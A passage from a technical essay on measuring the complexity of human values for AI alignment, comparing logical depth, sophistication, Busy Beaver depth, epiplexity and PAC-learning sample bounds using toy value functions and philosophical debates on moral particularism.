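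A million ones are shallow because a short loop prints them about as fast as a machine can write a million symbols. A million coin flips are shallow too, because hardly any such string has a program much shorter than itself. A program that stores the flips and prints them is therefore nearly the shortest, and it finishes in about a million steps.

A deep string has a short description, but all its short descriptions run slowly. Ay and colleagues give the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. A short program could find one by checking all possible proofs in order, but it would run for far longer than a program that copies out random symbols. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) shows that for any nontrivial question about what programs compute, such as whether they halt on a given input, the infinite sequence of answers for all programs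 is deep.

### The slow growth law

Bennett trusts the measure mainly because depth obeys a slow growth law. A fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability.

The proof for deterministic processes starts with a shallow x, meaning that some fast program p prints x and is compressible by less than s bits. If a fast process f turns x into y, then running p followed by f gives a fast program for y. A much shorter version of this combined program would also compress p, because p could be recovered from it. So the combined program is compressible by less than about s bits plus the length of f, and y isn't deep at that level of significance. The allowance for the length of f is necessary because a long enough f could contain y.

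Bennett illustrates the slow growth law with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. The second law of thermodynamics would allow the solution to turn into a culture of bacteria, but the slow growth law makes this extremely unlikely. If someone adds one bacterium, the culture grows readily. The culture's depth hardly changes as it grows, because the first bacterium already contained the evidence of a long history and the others are copies.

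If human values are deep, an AI that knew only physics would be like the sterile flask, because no fast process could get from physics to our values, except by luck. An AI that can study people is like the flask with the bacterium in it. Bennett calls y deep relative to x if every near-minimal program for computing y from x is slow. Human values could be very deep on their own and still be shallow relative to a living person, since a program could get the verdicts by asking that person. The difference between these two depths is the running-time counterpart of the difference between K(V) and K(V|D).

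### Re-running evolution

The replay in Arbital's thought experiment covers a hundred billion intelligent species. Even at one second per simulated history, running them one after another would take about 3,200 years.

Suppose that a direct statement of human values would take 8 million bits, or one megabyte, and that the replay takes 2,000. At any significance level well below 8 million bits, the direct statement is too long to count, so the depth of the values is the replay's running time. (A mixed program, which states some values and simulates the rest, might be somewhat faster.) Once the significance level reaches about 8 million bits, the direct statement qualifies and the depth falls to minutes or less. A programmer has the same choice between an impossibly long computation and a megabyte of specification, but K doesn't reflect it because K is only the 2,000-bit length of the replay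 program.

Logical depth measures how long the replay takes to compute, but it doesn't address Arbital's other objection, the suffering of the simulated minds, because a program that did arithmetic for the same number of steps would be just as slow without harming anyone.

Real values also depend on accidents. Bennett imagines replacing every chance event in the Earth's history with the output of a deterministic formula that only looks random. The living things in that world would have very little Kolmogorov complexity but about the same depth as those in ours. The replayed history is one such world.

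Real human values are deep only if a program that simulates history can be shorter than one that states the values directly. Suppose the direct statement takes 8 million bits and the accidents that shaped our values take 5 million. A program that contains the accidents and simulates everything else is nearly 3 million bits shorter than the direct statement, so the values are deep at significance levels up to about 3 million. If the accidents also take 8 million bits, the simulation saves nothing and the values are shallow. Some saving seems likely, because natural selection makes certain drives, such as a taste for fatty food, fairly predictable, but we don't know how large it is.

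The argument has another gap, because an equally short program might reach the same verdicts much faster than the replay does. Bennett noted that researchers couldn't rule out such shortcuts even for simple systems, because nobody had proved that some problems solvable with little memory take a very long time to solve. In principle, we could show that a string is deep by checking every program that prints it quickly, though the work would be exponential. We can never prove that a string is shallow, because that requires a lower bound on K.

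### Shallow values that are hard to specify

The scores below assume that the significance level is a few thousand bits and that a direct statement of the replay's verdicts would be much longer than that.

| Value function | Approximate K | Logical depth | Fastest program that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond rule | A short program | Seconds | Checks the atoms in each outcome |
| Random table | 8,000 bits plus a short program | Seconds | Looks up each verdict |
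| Rulebook | 8,000 bits plus a short program | Seconds | Applies the 200 rules |
| Keyed cipher | 128 bits plus a short program | Seconds | Mixes the key with each outcome's number |
| Replayed history | A short program | Thousands of years at least | Simulates evolution |

Depth is the only one of the measures that singles out the replayed history. It also handles irrelevant detail well. According to Bennett, passing a string through a noisy channel leaves its depth about the same and lowers only the significance. If the smell of bread flipped 1% of the replay's verdicts, K would rise by about 81,000 bits, but the depth would barely change.

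But logical depth rates the random table and the rulebook the same as the diamond rule, although someone would have to write down 8,000 arbitrary bits to specify either of them. A post on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls Bennett's notion "a difficult definition to work with" and says a measure of useful information should ignore random strings because we can make our own by flipping coins. That is a good reason when any random string will do, but the random table needs a particular one. A fresh set of 8,000 flips would give the wrong verdict on about half of the kinds of outcome.

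The keyed cipher fails differently. Its value function is shallow, because anyone with the key can compute all million verdicts in seconds. But someone who has only the verdicts would have to search for the key, and a computer trying a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

Bennett calls an object cryptic if it is hard to compute a near-minimal program for the object from the object itself. The program is then deep relative to the object, even if the object is shallow. The cipher is cryptic up to a significance level of about 128 bits, but the work of finding the program falls steadily as the level rises towards that point. A search program that contains 28 bits of the key has 2¹⁰⁰ keys left to try, and one that contains all 128 bits has no searching to do. Crypticity therefore comes closer than depth to measuring the work of finding a specification, which was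 the fourth question for any measure.

### Depth and sophistication on one scale

Depth is measured in running time and sophistication in bits, so comparing them requires a conversion. The Busy Beaver function, BB(n), is the longest running time of any program of at most n bits that eventually halts. No program can compute BB(n) for every n, because we could then solve the halting problem by running each n-bit program for BB(n) steps and concluding that any program still running would never halt.

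The inverse function, bb(t), is the length of the shortest program that halts after at least t steps. A program that counts to 10¹⁰⁰ takes a few dozen bits, so bb(10¹⁰⁰) is a few dozen. A string's Busy Beaver depth, in bits, is bb applied to its depth.

Antunes and colleagues proved that Busy Beaver depth and sophistication are nearly the same function of the significance level. For a string x of length n and some fixed number e,

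Busy Beaver depth of x at level c + e log n ≤ soph(x, c) + e log n

soph(x, c + e log n) ≤ Busy Beaver depth of x at level c + e log n

The upper inequality follows from the model p and data d that give x its sophistication. Because p halts on every input, it has a maximum running time on data of the same length as d. A program can compute that time from p and the length of d alone, and then count up to it. This program is only slightly longer than p, yet it runs at least as long as p takes to print x from d. So the Busy Beaver depth of x is at most slightly more than the length of p.

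For the lower inequality, suppose a program of k bits prints x within BB(m) steps. We run all k-bit and m-bit programs side by side, list the outputs of the k-bit programs as they appear, and draw a line under the list each time an m-bit program halts. There are at most 2ᵐ lines, and x appears before the last of them. The lines divide the list into segments, and the segment containing x can serve as a model of x. Identifying this segment takes about m bits, so the sophistication of x is at most about m.

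The two-part description is short enough to qualify because it takes about k bits, no longer than the program we started with. If the segment contains 2ʲ strings, specifying the position of x in it takes j bits. The whole list has at most 2ᵏ strings, so at most 2ᵏ⁻ʲ segments can be that large, and k − j bits are enough to identify the right one.

Antunes and colleagues add that effective complexity without constraints also differs from Busy Beaver depth by at most logarithmic terms. Vereshchagin and Shen get the same curve from Bennett's depth as from their own definition.

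The agreement is loose because sophistication is very unstable. For a million verdicts, log n is only about 20, but shifting the significance level by that much can change sophistication enormously. The logarithmic terms can't be reduced to constants, because at some fixed significance levels, infinitely many strings have a Busy Beaver depth close to their full length, while their sophistication at level zero stays below a fixed bound.

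### A threshold for depth

Before that theorem, Ay and colleagues had found that depth jumps sharply once effective complexity passes a threshold. The threshold is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the number K(x), plus some constants. For a million verdicts, writing down K(x) takes at most about 20 bits. Above the threshold, the depth of x exceeds f(K(x)), where f can be any increasing function that a short program computes. As an example of f(n), they suggest a tower of n's, n levels high, in which each n is the exponent of the one below. For n = 3 the tower is about 7.6 trillion, and for n = 4 it has about 8 × 10¹⁵³ digits.

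To see why, suppose that some near-shortest program prints x within f(K(x)) steps. Consider all the strings that programs of about that length print within that time, and make them equally likely. The resulting distribution is a good theory of x. Describing it takes only the number K(x), the significance level and the function f, x is as typical as any other member, and the total information is close to K(x). So the effective complexity of x is small. It follows that a string with larger effective complexity has no near-shortest program that fast. (The proof needs a technical condition on x, which most strings meet.)

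Below the threshold, depth can be minimal. Random strings lie just under the threshold and take no longer to compute than to copy out. Ay and colleagues compare the jump in depth to a phase transition in physics.

The replayed history also falls within the time limit, even though nobody could ever run the replay. If K(V) is 2,000 bits and f(n) = 2ⁿ, the limit is about 10⁶⁰² steps, which is enough for any plausible replay. The history's effective complexity is therefore tiny. Its Busy Beaver depth is also tiny, since a replay of 10¹⁰⁰ steps scores a few dozen bits, hardly more than a one-second calculation. Converting running time to Busy Beaver depth makes depth agree with sophistication, but it also removes the one advantage depth had for measuring values.

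Without limits on computing time, three of the four candidates therefore largely measure how much information a string contains about which programs halt. The exceptions are K and versions of effective complexity whose constraints bring it close to K. Ordinary depth, measured in steps, is useful because it distinguishes seconds from millennia, a difference that disappears on the Busy Beaver scale.

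### Depth as something to value

Some writers have also used logical depth to measure how good an outcome is. According to *Measuring complexity*, an object's logical depth can measure the effort of designing it and, in some cases, its value. The computer scientist Jean-Paul Delahaye and the philosopher Clément Vidal go further and propose an ethics in which organized complexity is good in itself. They use logical depth as a first approximation of organized complexity. The idea has some appeal because it explains why destroying a library or a species seems worse than scattering a heap of sand, although the sand may take more bits to describe.

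If an AI took this as its goal, the goal would be short, because depth can be defined in a few lines. According to the complexity of value thesis, simple, directly stated goals like this will fail, and Bennett's account of depth suggests how. In that account, copying a string hardly changes its depth, and a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the long history that produced it. An AI that cared only about depth would therefore have little reason to keep a living forest once it had a frozen sample.

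A proposal on LessWrong tried to avoid such results by having a superintelligent AI maximize a score based on the depth of the future relative to human history, so that the AI would build on what humanity had done instead of discarding it. In the discussion, the proposal's author distinguished preserving humanity from creating a good world, and suggested combining the score with other functions to make more progress on the second. Two other concerns came up. The patterns the score favored might look like noise to us, and depth, like K, depends on the choice of universal computer.

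The worry about noise seems well founded. Requiring a future to depend on our past is much weaker than requiring it to be one we would want. A future with nobody left alive might score very well if it contained an archive of human history and the result of some enormous, pointless calculation on that archive.

These proposals concern the depth of outcomes, which can differ greatly from the depth of the value function that favors them. In Go, for example, checking who has won is quick, so the value function for winning is shallow. A perfect game has low K because a short program can search every line of play and print the best one, but that search would take far too long to run. The game is therefore deep unless an equally short program can find it faster.

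The same search gives a general bound. For a value function V that ranks the outcomes on a list,

K(best outcome) ≤ K(V) + K(list) + a constant

If several outcomes tie, the bound applies to the first of them on the list, not to every outcome that a simple goal permits. The equation sin x = 0, for example, is short and has the solution 0, but every whole multiple of π also solves it, and some of those multiples are enormously complex.

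Wei Dai's point that complex values need not lead to complex outcomes also applies to depth, since deep values need not lead to deep outcomes. We might be able to learn an alien species' value judgments only by replaying its whole evolution, and then find that it most wants a universe filled with copies of one simple pattern.

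## Measures for a learner with limited computing time

By every measure so far, the keyed cipher is either simple or at most a little more complex than its 128-bit key. But a system that learns values from examples doesn't have the key, so the cipher's outputs look random to it. In January 2026, Finzi and colleagues proposed epiplexity, a measure meant to capture how much structure a learner with limited computing time can extract from data.

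### Why the cipher looks random

A pseudorandom generator is a fast procedure that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of k, the seed's length. A fast test may do slightly better than chance, but its advantage must shrink faster than 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k as k grows. Equivalently, no fast program given the earlier bits of the string can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

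The keyed cipher uses a pseudorandom function, which has to pass a harder test. The tester can see the function's output for any inputs they choose, and still can't tell it from a function whose outputs all come from coin flips. One common construction encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret key. The software library JAX produces its random numbers this way.

Both definitions rest on the standard assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The definitions also describe what happens as keys get longer, whereas for a fixed 128-bit key the practical claim is that no known attack is much faster than trying all the keys. Someone who had seen how the cipher classified 999,999 outcomes would therefore have about a 50% chance of guessing how it classified the last one.

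Putting a time limit on Kolmogorov complexity doesn't change the cipher's score, because the program that contains the key runs quickly. Finding that program is slow. *The program is still there* (2026) considers search methods that learn only from how well each candidate program scores. Under certain conditions, the worst-case work for such a search grows at least exponentially with the length of the shortest program. Building knowledge into the search reduces what is left to find by at most the amount of knowledge built in.

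### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Epiplexity comes from a two-part description with a time limit. The model is now a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data. Within T steps, it must be able to produce a random sample and to calculate the probability of any given data. Let X be the data, treated as random, and let |P| be the program's length in bits. The best model, P*, is the one that minimizes

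|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E is the average over the data that might occur. If two programs tie, the shorter one wins. The two parts of the minimum are

epiplexity: S(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

The best model of a million coin flips is a short program that gives every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is tiny and the entropy is a million bits. For a million ones, both are tiny.

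With a randomly drawn key, the cipher's million verdicts have almost a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Suppose a fast model could usually encode a string of n verdicts in at most n − t bits. It would have to give each such string a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁻ᵗ⁾. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵗ strings can be that likely, and n coin flips would produce one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. Checking the model's probabilities would then distinguish the cipher from coin flips, which contradicts the assumption that the cipher is pseudorandom.

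A learner with unlimited computing time would find only 128 bits of entropy in the same verdicts, because the key determines them all. Both new quantities therefore depend on the learner as well as the data. More computing time usually raises epiplexity and lowers entropy, because the learner can find patterns in what had looked like noise.

The chain rule for conditional complexity also fails once time is limited. If Y is the output of a one-way function and X is its input, predicting X and then Y is easier than predicting Y and then X, although an observer with unlimited time would find the two orders equally hard. This weakens the earlier conclusion that values can be recovered from human behavior to the extent that they help explain it, because that conclusion assumes unlimited time. When time is limited, values might explain behavior very well and still be infeasible to work out from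 it, as with the cipher's key.

### Structure created by computation

A short program can produce data whose best feasible model is much longer than the program. Finzi and colleagues showed this with elementary cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off. At each step, a cell's new state depends on its current state and those of its two neighbors. These three states have eight possible combinations, so eight bits specify the rule.

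In one experiment, researchers trained neural networks to predict what a cellular automaton's row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps. Rule 15 produced little epiplexity and little entropy, because its behavior is periodic and the networks learned it quickly. Rule 30 produced as much entropy as possible and no epiplexity, because the networks never improved. Rule 54 produced a lot of epiplexity. Its patterns move along the row and collide, and the networks kept getting better at predicting them. Kolmogorov complexity hardly distinguishes the three, since their programs differ only in the eight bits that specify the rule.

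In a further experiment with rule 54, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others also wrote out intermediate rows. As computing power increased, the direct networks at first did better and their epiplexity rose. Beyond a threshold, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. Learning complicated patterns helped only when there was too little computing time to run the rule itself.

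Another experiment resembles a very small version of the search for the cipher's key. The networks had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, but the researchers hid up to five of the starting cells. The computing power needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the networks were checking every combination of hidden values. Five hidden cells have 32 possible combinations, compared with more than 10³⁸ for a 128-bit key.

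### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can search through all programs for P*, so researchers train neural networks and estimate how much information they absorb. The simplest method uses the loss curve, which plots the number of bits a network needs to encode each new example as training goes on:

S ≈ the sum over all examples of (loss when the network first saw the example − loss under the final network)

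This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose a network learning the rulebook can only guess at first, so its loss is one bit per verdict. If the loss then falls in a straight line to zero over 16,000 examples, the area is ½ × 16,000 × 1 = 8,000 bits. If the verdicts were coin flips, the loss would stay at one bit and the area would be zero.

The method is only a heuristic. It takes the number of bits needed to describe the network and its training data together, and subtracts the number needed to describe the data given the network. The subtraction relies on the chain rule, which doesn't hold under a time limit.

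A second method trains a student network on examples that the student generates. At each step, the student proposes a series of candidates, and a teacher network, usually one trained on real data, accepts one of them. A record of which candidates the teacher accepted is enough to reconstruct the student, and that record is short when the two networks nearly agree. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a valid code, which the loss-curve method doesn't provide. One remaining flaw is that the code includes anything the student learned early in training and later forgot.

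The teacher-student method typically takes two to ten times as long as the loss-curve method. The loss-curve estimates are usually several times larger, although the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly. An estimate of 8,000 bits could therefore be several times too high or too low, but a large difference between two datasets is more trustworthy. Finzi and colleagues used the teacher-student method to compare 5 billion tokens (units of data such as characters or pixels) each of web text, chess games and small images. The text had the most epiplexity. The images had the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was unpredictable detail.

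### Transfer to new tasks

If epiplexity measures structure that a network can reuse, training on data with higher epiplexity should help with other tasks. Finzi and colleagues tested this with two versions of the same chess records. In one, the moves came before the final position, which a simple procedure can work out from them. In the other, the final position came first, so the network had to infer the moves that led to it. The second version was harder to predict and had higher epiplexity.

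They then trained networks from both groups on 50,000 examples of each of two new tasks. The networks that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but about equally good at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues stress that higher epiplexity doesn't guarantee better performance on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure, not its content. For example, a library of novels could have very high epiplexity without teaching a network what makes a friendship real.

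Later evidence for a general link is positive but modest. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained separate networks on five kinds of text and tested each on seven tasks. Epiplexity correlated with average accuracy (0.88), but with only five data points this was barely significant (p = 0.05). When they used predicted gains in epiplexity to choose training data, a network with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 43.3% on ten tasks, compared with 42.2% without selection and 42.8% with the best earlier method.

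*PRECOCIAL* (2026) measured the epiplexity of data that computer programs generated for pretraining language models. Programs whose data had more epiplexity generally led to better models, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between epiplexity and the models' later error on ordinary text. But epiplexity was poor at ranking similar programs. In two of three automated searches for better programs, an earlier program had more epiplexity than the final one, although the final one gave better results.

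### Where the rulebook's bits belong

We can apply the measure to values by using a million examples as the data, each pairing an outcome with its verdict. The model has to predict the verdict from the outcome, and Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of epiplexity for this case.

Suppose about half of the outcomes are acceptable. A model of the rulebook that contains no rules predicts no better than chance, so encoding the verdicts takes about one bit each, or a million bits in all. A model that contains the rules takes about 10,000 bits and gets every verdict right. Including the rules therefore makes the total description shorter, and the rulebook's epiplexity is 8,000 bits plus the length of a short program.

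This assumes that the rulebook is fixed. If the data could come from any of the 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible rulebooks, no program written in advance could contain the right rules, and the rules would count as entropy.

It also assumes that the model judges each example separately, as a network does once training has ended, but the definition allows a program that learns as it reads the examples. An ideal program that did this would contain no rules and would lose only about 8,000 bits on guesses while working them out. Its total would be about the same as the total for the model with the rules, so the 8,000 bits could end up in either part. A program that compared all 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ rulebooks would exceed any realistic time limit. But each rule has only about a trillion possible versions, so a program that identified the rules one at a time might be fast enough.

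### Repeated examples and the random table

The random table's score depends on how often each kind of outcome appears. If each of the 8,000 kinds appears once, storing its verdict adds one bit to the model and removes one bit from the data. The total length stays the same, and ties are broken in favor of the shorter program, so the coin flips count as entropy. In the full list of a million outcomes, each kind appears about 125 times. Storing a verdict then adds one bit to the model and removes about 125 from the data, so the model includes the whole table.

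Here too, a program that learns as it reads could change the answer, by remembering the first verdict for each kind and copying it afterwards. Such a program is short and fast, so under the definition as written, the 8,000 bits could count as entropy again. A network that judges each example separately has to memorize the table in its parameters.

Machine learning researchers usually treat memorization as a fault. When Qiu and colleagues trained a network repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, their guarantee of its performance on new data was best after about one pass, then got worse as the network memorized more. They used a single pass to compare the structure in different datasets so that random information wouldn't count. But an AI learning the random table would have to learn the random information.

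### Two scores for the keyed cipher

The definition limits how long a model may run, but not how long it may take to find. If the cipher's key is fixed, the best model contains the 128 bits and predicts every verdict. Finzi and colleagues use such models to prove that epiplexity can grow without limit. Any one short program can do well on only a tiny share of the possible keys, so for some keys the best model must be longer. Their proof guarantees only that epiplexity can grow as fast as the logarithm of the data's length.

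The estimates from neural networks give the opposite result because they include the computing time used in training, and no feasible amount of training would find the key. The loss would stay at one bit per verdict, so the estimated epiplexity would be close to zero and the estimated entropy about a million bits.

The table shows the scores for a million examples when the model judges each one separately. A short program again means one of roughly 2,000 bits or less.

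| Value function | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond rule | A short program | About 0 |
| Random table | 8,000 bits plus a short program | About 0 |
| Rulebook | 8,000 bits plus a short program | About 0 |
| Rulebook with 1% random errors | 8,000 bits plus a short program | 81,000 bits |
| Keyed cipher, if the model may contain the key | 128 bits plus a short program | About 0 |
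| Keyed cipher, if training has to find the key | A short program at most | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Replayed history | Unknown, possibly large | Unknown |

The cipher's entropy reflects how hard the cipher is to learn, but its epiplexity doesn't. A builder who looked only at epiplexity would think the cipher was as easy to learn as the diamond rule. The entropy also doesn't show that the verdicts matter, since a million bits of irrelevant noise would have the same entropy.

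The replayed history no longer counts as simple, because the replay takes far too long to run. For the same reason, Finzi and colleagues treat natural data in general as having high epiplexity. As with Aaronson's time-limited measure, the score depends on the number of bits needed to describe the regularities that a fast program can use, and nobody knows that number.

### Faults repaired and faults that remain

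Epiplexity handles the distracted judge much better than sophistication does, because it counts the judge's rules as part of the model and the random errors as entropy. Sophistication could separate the two only when several people shared a rulebook. With epiplexity, the many separate examples have the same effect. A constant leniency caused by the smell of bread would still count as a rule.

The time-limited interpreter keeps sophistication low for every ordinary string, but it doesn't keep epiplexity low, because epiplexity's models must calculate probabilities quickly. To find a string's probability, the interpreter would have to add up the probabilities of all the programs that print it.

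Epiplexity also doesn't require a significance level. But near ties in total description length can still move thousands of bits between the model and the data, as with the random table. Epiplexity still depends on the choice of programming language, and in practice the estimates also depend on the type of network.

A more serious gap for measuring values is that epiplexity favors bits that often improve predictions, regardless of how much each bit matters. The best model includes a 40-bit rule only if the rule saves more than 40 bits, for example by settling more than 40 verdicts that the model would otherwise have to guess at even odds. If the rule settles only 30, the best model leaves it out, however important it is.

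*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses a variant that measures how much information a learner's internal state contains about a chosen feature of its environment. If that feature were human values, the variant would exclude structure unrelated to them. Someone would still have to specify the feature, as with the constraints in effective complexity. The variant would also still count a bit about park benches as much as a bit about consciousness.

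## How much data it takes to learn a complex value

Arbital compares defining worthwhile happiness by hand to writing a rule that recognizes pictures of cats, and treats both as impossible. But computers learned to recognize cats from large collections of labelled pictures. Sample complexity is the number of labelled examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. For values, a labelled example is an outcome paired with the correct verdict on it.

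### A bound from the length of the rule

Karlin (2017), in *CSE 522*, a set of lecture notes, explains the standard framework, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It starts with a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is right. The learner receives m outcomes, drawn independently from some probability distribution, with their correct verdicts. It then picks any rule in H that fits all m examples. The rule's error is the probability that it misjudges a new outcome from the same distribution. If

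m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the examples has an error below ε.

A rule with an error of ε or more fits a random example with probability at most 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e⁻ᵋᵐ. There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e⁻ᵋᵐ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

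For 8,000 unknown bits, H contains 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ rules and ln|H| is about 5,545. With an error of at most 1% and a confidence of 99%, the bound is about 555,000 examples. For the keyed cipher's 128 bits, it is about 9,300. Each extra bit adds about 69 examples. Cutting the risk of failure from 1% to one in a million adds only about 900 examples, but halving the permitted error doubles the total.

These numbers are enough for any distribution, and easy cases need far fewer. But any method needs at least 8,000 yes-or-no labels to reliably recover 8,000 arbitrary bits, because each label provides at most one bit of information.

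H can also be the set of all rules that take fewer than b bits to write in some description language, provided someone chooses the language before seeing the examples. The number of examples needed then grows in proportion to b. If the language includes concepts the learner already has, b depends on the conditional complexity of the values given those concepts, not their full complexity. With Carlsmith's estimate of 50 bits for pointing to a concept in a trained model, the learner would need about 3,900 examples.

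Karlin leaves running time aside because data is often the limiting resource. Course notes from the University of Illinois define a set of rules as learnable only if an efficient method can learn it. The cipher is learnable by Karlin's standard but not by this one. A wrong key gives the wrong verdict about half the time, so 150 examples would almost certainly rule out every wrong key, but no efficient method can find the right one.

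The table is for a learner that must reach an error of at most 1% with 99% confidence, and that already knows the cipher's procedure and the general format of the random table and the rulebook.

| Value function | Bits to learn | Examples that suffice | Could a fast learner use them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond rule | Up to 2,000 | 139,000 | Yes, if it already has concepts for atoms and bonds |
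| Random table | 8,000 | 555,000 | Yes, by memorizing verdicts |
| Rulebook | 8,000 | 555,000 | Possibly, if it can find the rules one at a time |
| Keyed cipher | 128 | 9,300 | No |
| Replayed history | Up to 2,000 | 139,000 | Not by finding the replay, which is too slow to run |

Mistakes in the labels raise the cost. If no rule fits every example, the learner has to pick the one that fits best, and Karlin gives a different bound:

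m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

With this many examples, every rule's error rate on the examples is probably within ε of its true error rate. For 8,000 bits and ε = 0.01, that takes about 28 million examples, 50 times as many as before. More data averages out random mistakes, but not constant ones such as the leniency caused by the smell of bread.

### The bits that the examples leave open

Suppose each of the random table's 8,000 kinds of outcome is equally likely to turn up. The chance that a particular kind is still missing after m examples is

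(1 − 1/8,000)ᵐ ≈ e^(−m/8,000)

After 24,000 examples, about 5% of the kinds, or 400, haven't appeared. The verdict on each is an independent coin flip. The examples have determined 950 of the table's 1,000 bytes and left 50 undetermined, the same proportions as in Arbital's warning about labelled data.

A learner that guesses the missing verdicts gets about half of them right, so its overall error is only 2.5%. Removing the remaining ambiguity is slow because it takes about 77,000 examples on average to see every kind, and the last kind alone accounts for about 8,000 of them. A learner that can tell when a kind is new could do much better by asking about the 400 missing kinds directly.

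Rare kinds make the problem worse. Suppose 400 of the kinds together account for one outcome in 10,000, so each turns up about once in 4 million outcomes. Even 555,000 examples would leave about 350 of these kinds unseen, and seeing 95% of them would take around 12 million examples. The guarantee would still hold, because a rule that got all 400 wrong would misjudge only 0.01% of outcomes.

The guarantee is about average error over the situations sampled. Karlin points out that the framework's only assumption about the distribution is that the training examples and the later tests both come from it. If an AI's own actions made rare situations common, its average error on the old distribution would be weak evidence about its error on the new one.

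### How shared features help

The rulebook works better for rare kinds because one rule covers many of them. A learner that has worked out the rule against deception from examples of everyday lies can apply it to a form of deception that wasn't in the examples.

The advantage grows with the number of kinds of outcome. Slides from the University of Wisconsin give the example of rules that require some features, forbid others and ignore the rest. An outcome might be acceptable if someone benefits and nobody is deceived, whatever else is true of it. With 100 yes-or-no features there are 3¹⁰⁰ such rules, so about 11,400 examples are enough for 1% error with 99% confidence. But the same features give 2¹⁰⁰ kinds of outcome, which is more than 10³⁰. If a separate coin flip decided whether each kind was acceptable, nobody could collect enough examples to learn the resulting table.

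Shared features don't help when a feature never varies in the examples. If every good life in the data belongs to a conscious person, a rulebook that requires consciousness and one that doesn't will both have zero error on the sampled situations. Another million examples of the same sort wouldn't separate them, so the 40 bits that specify the consciousness requirement would remain undetermined.

### Whether moral concepts have a pattern to learn

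The guarantee for rules that fit perfectly assumes that some rule in H gives the right verdicts. Some philosophers doubt that any set of principles could do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) quotes John McDowell's view that people know what to do "not by applying universal principles, but by being a certain kind of person".

Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, discusses the related thesis that morality is "shapeless", meaning that the actions a moral word applies to have no non-moral feature in common. A killing, a lie and a broken promise might all be wrong without their non-moral descriptions sharing anything that sets wrong actions apart from others. McDowell inferred that someone who had only non-moral descriptions might never learn to apply a moral word to new cases.

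Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, argued in the opposite direction. People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. In Tsu's account of their argument, the best explanation for this is that the examples share a pattern, even if it is enormously complicated. They also give an example of how closely moral judgments follow non-moral facts. Someone hears that a person broke a promise and judges the action wrong, then judges it right on learning that it saved a life, then wrong again on learning that it cost many more lives.

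The random table supports part of this argument. Each verdict in it depends entirely on the kind of outcome, but the acceptable kinds have nothing in common. A learner can memorize the table but does no better than chance on new kinds. So anyone who reliably judges new kinds of case must be using something that connects them to old ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides of the debate generally accept that a complete list linking non-moral facts to moral verdicts wouldn't count as a set of principles, because it would explain nothing.

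The cases can be connected without all sharing a single feature. Tsu cites experiments by Eleanor Rosch in which people took longer to recognize that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, which suggests that they learn the features of typical examples. The philosopher John Horty proposes that people learn defaults, such as "birds fly", together with the circumstances that override them. These are good objections to the idea that all wrong actions must have something in common, but they don't show that a finite description is impossible. A program can encode either a list of defaults and exceptions or a set of typical features with a measure of similarity, and the bound on examples applies to both.

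Jay Garfield also objects that a pattern people can learn would have to be short and clear, yet nobody has managed to state one even for the word "game". The bound gives some reason to doubt that a learnable pattern must be short and clear. A child who heard 84 verdicts a day would have heard about 555,000 by the age of 18, enough to learn an arbitrary 8,000-bit rule to within 1%, and the bound doesn't require the learner to put the rule into words. Garfield's objection is more persuasive for computing time, since even a short pattern may be infeasible to find.

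McDowell's own explanation is that people who use a moral word correctly share a way of life, including a sense of what is funny, outrageous or forgivable. Tsu gives the example of a grown man who dances in colorful clothes for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see this as filial piety, while an outsider could watch it several times and still not understand why it is filial piety.

If McDowell is right, verdicts paired with physical descriptions are poor data for learning values. The pattern in those verdicts could take a very long description given only physical facts, but a fairly short one given facts about how people react. Values would then be hard to write down as principles, but not impossible to learn from people. Human reactions have a finite description if they depend only on what is in people's heads. The earlier estimate for one person's genome and lifetime experience was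 31 billion bits. Learning that many arbitrary bits to within 1% from yes-or-no verdicts could take about 2 trillion examples, so a learner would need richer data.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge allow that the same fact can count for an action in one case and against it in another. If a remark is funny, that is usually a reason to make it, but perhaps not if it is also offensive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that people could still judge new cases reliably only if the possible reasons were finite in number, as were the conditions that cancel or enable them in regular ways. Some critics reply that moral wisdom is a wide-ranging skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances. People would then be like the learner in Karlin's notes, who has a guarantee only for situations like those in the sample.

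### Communicating many objectives

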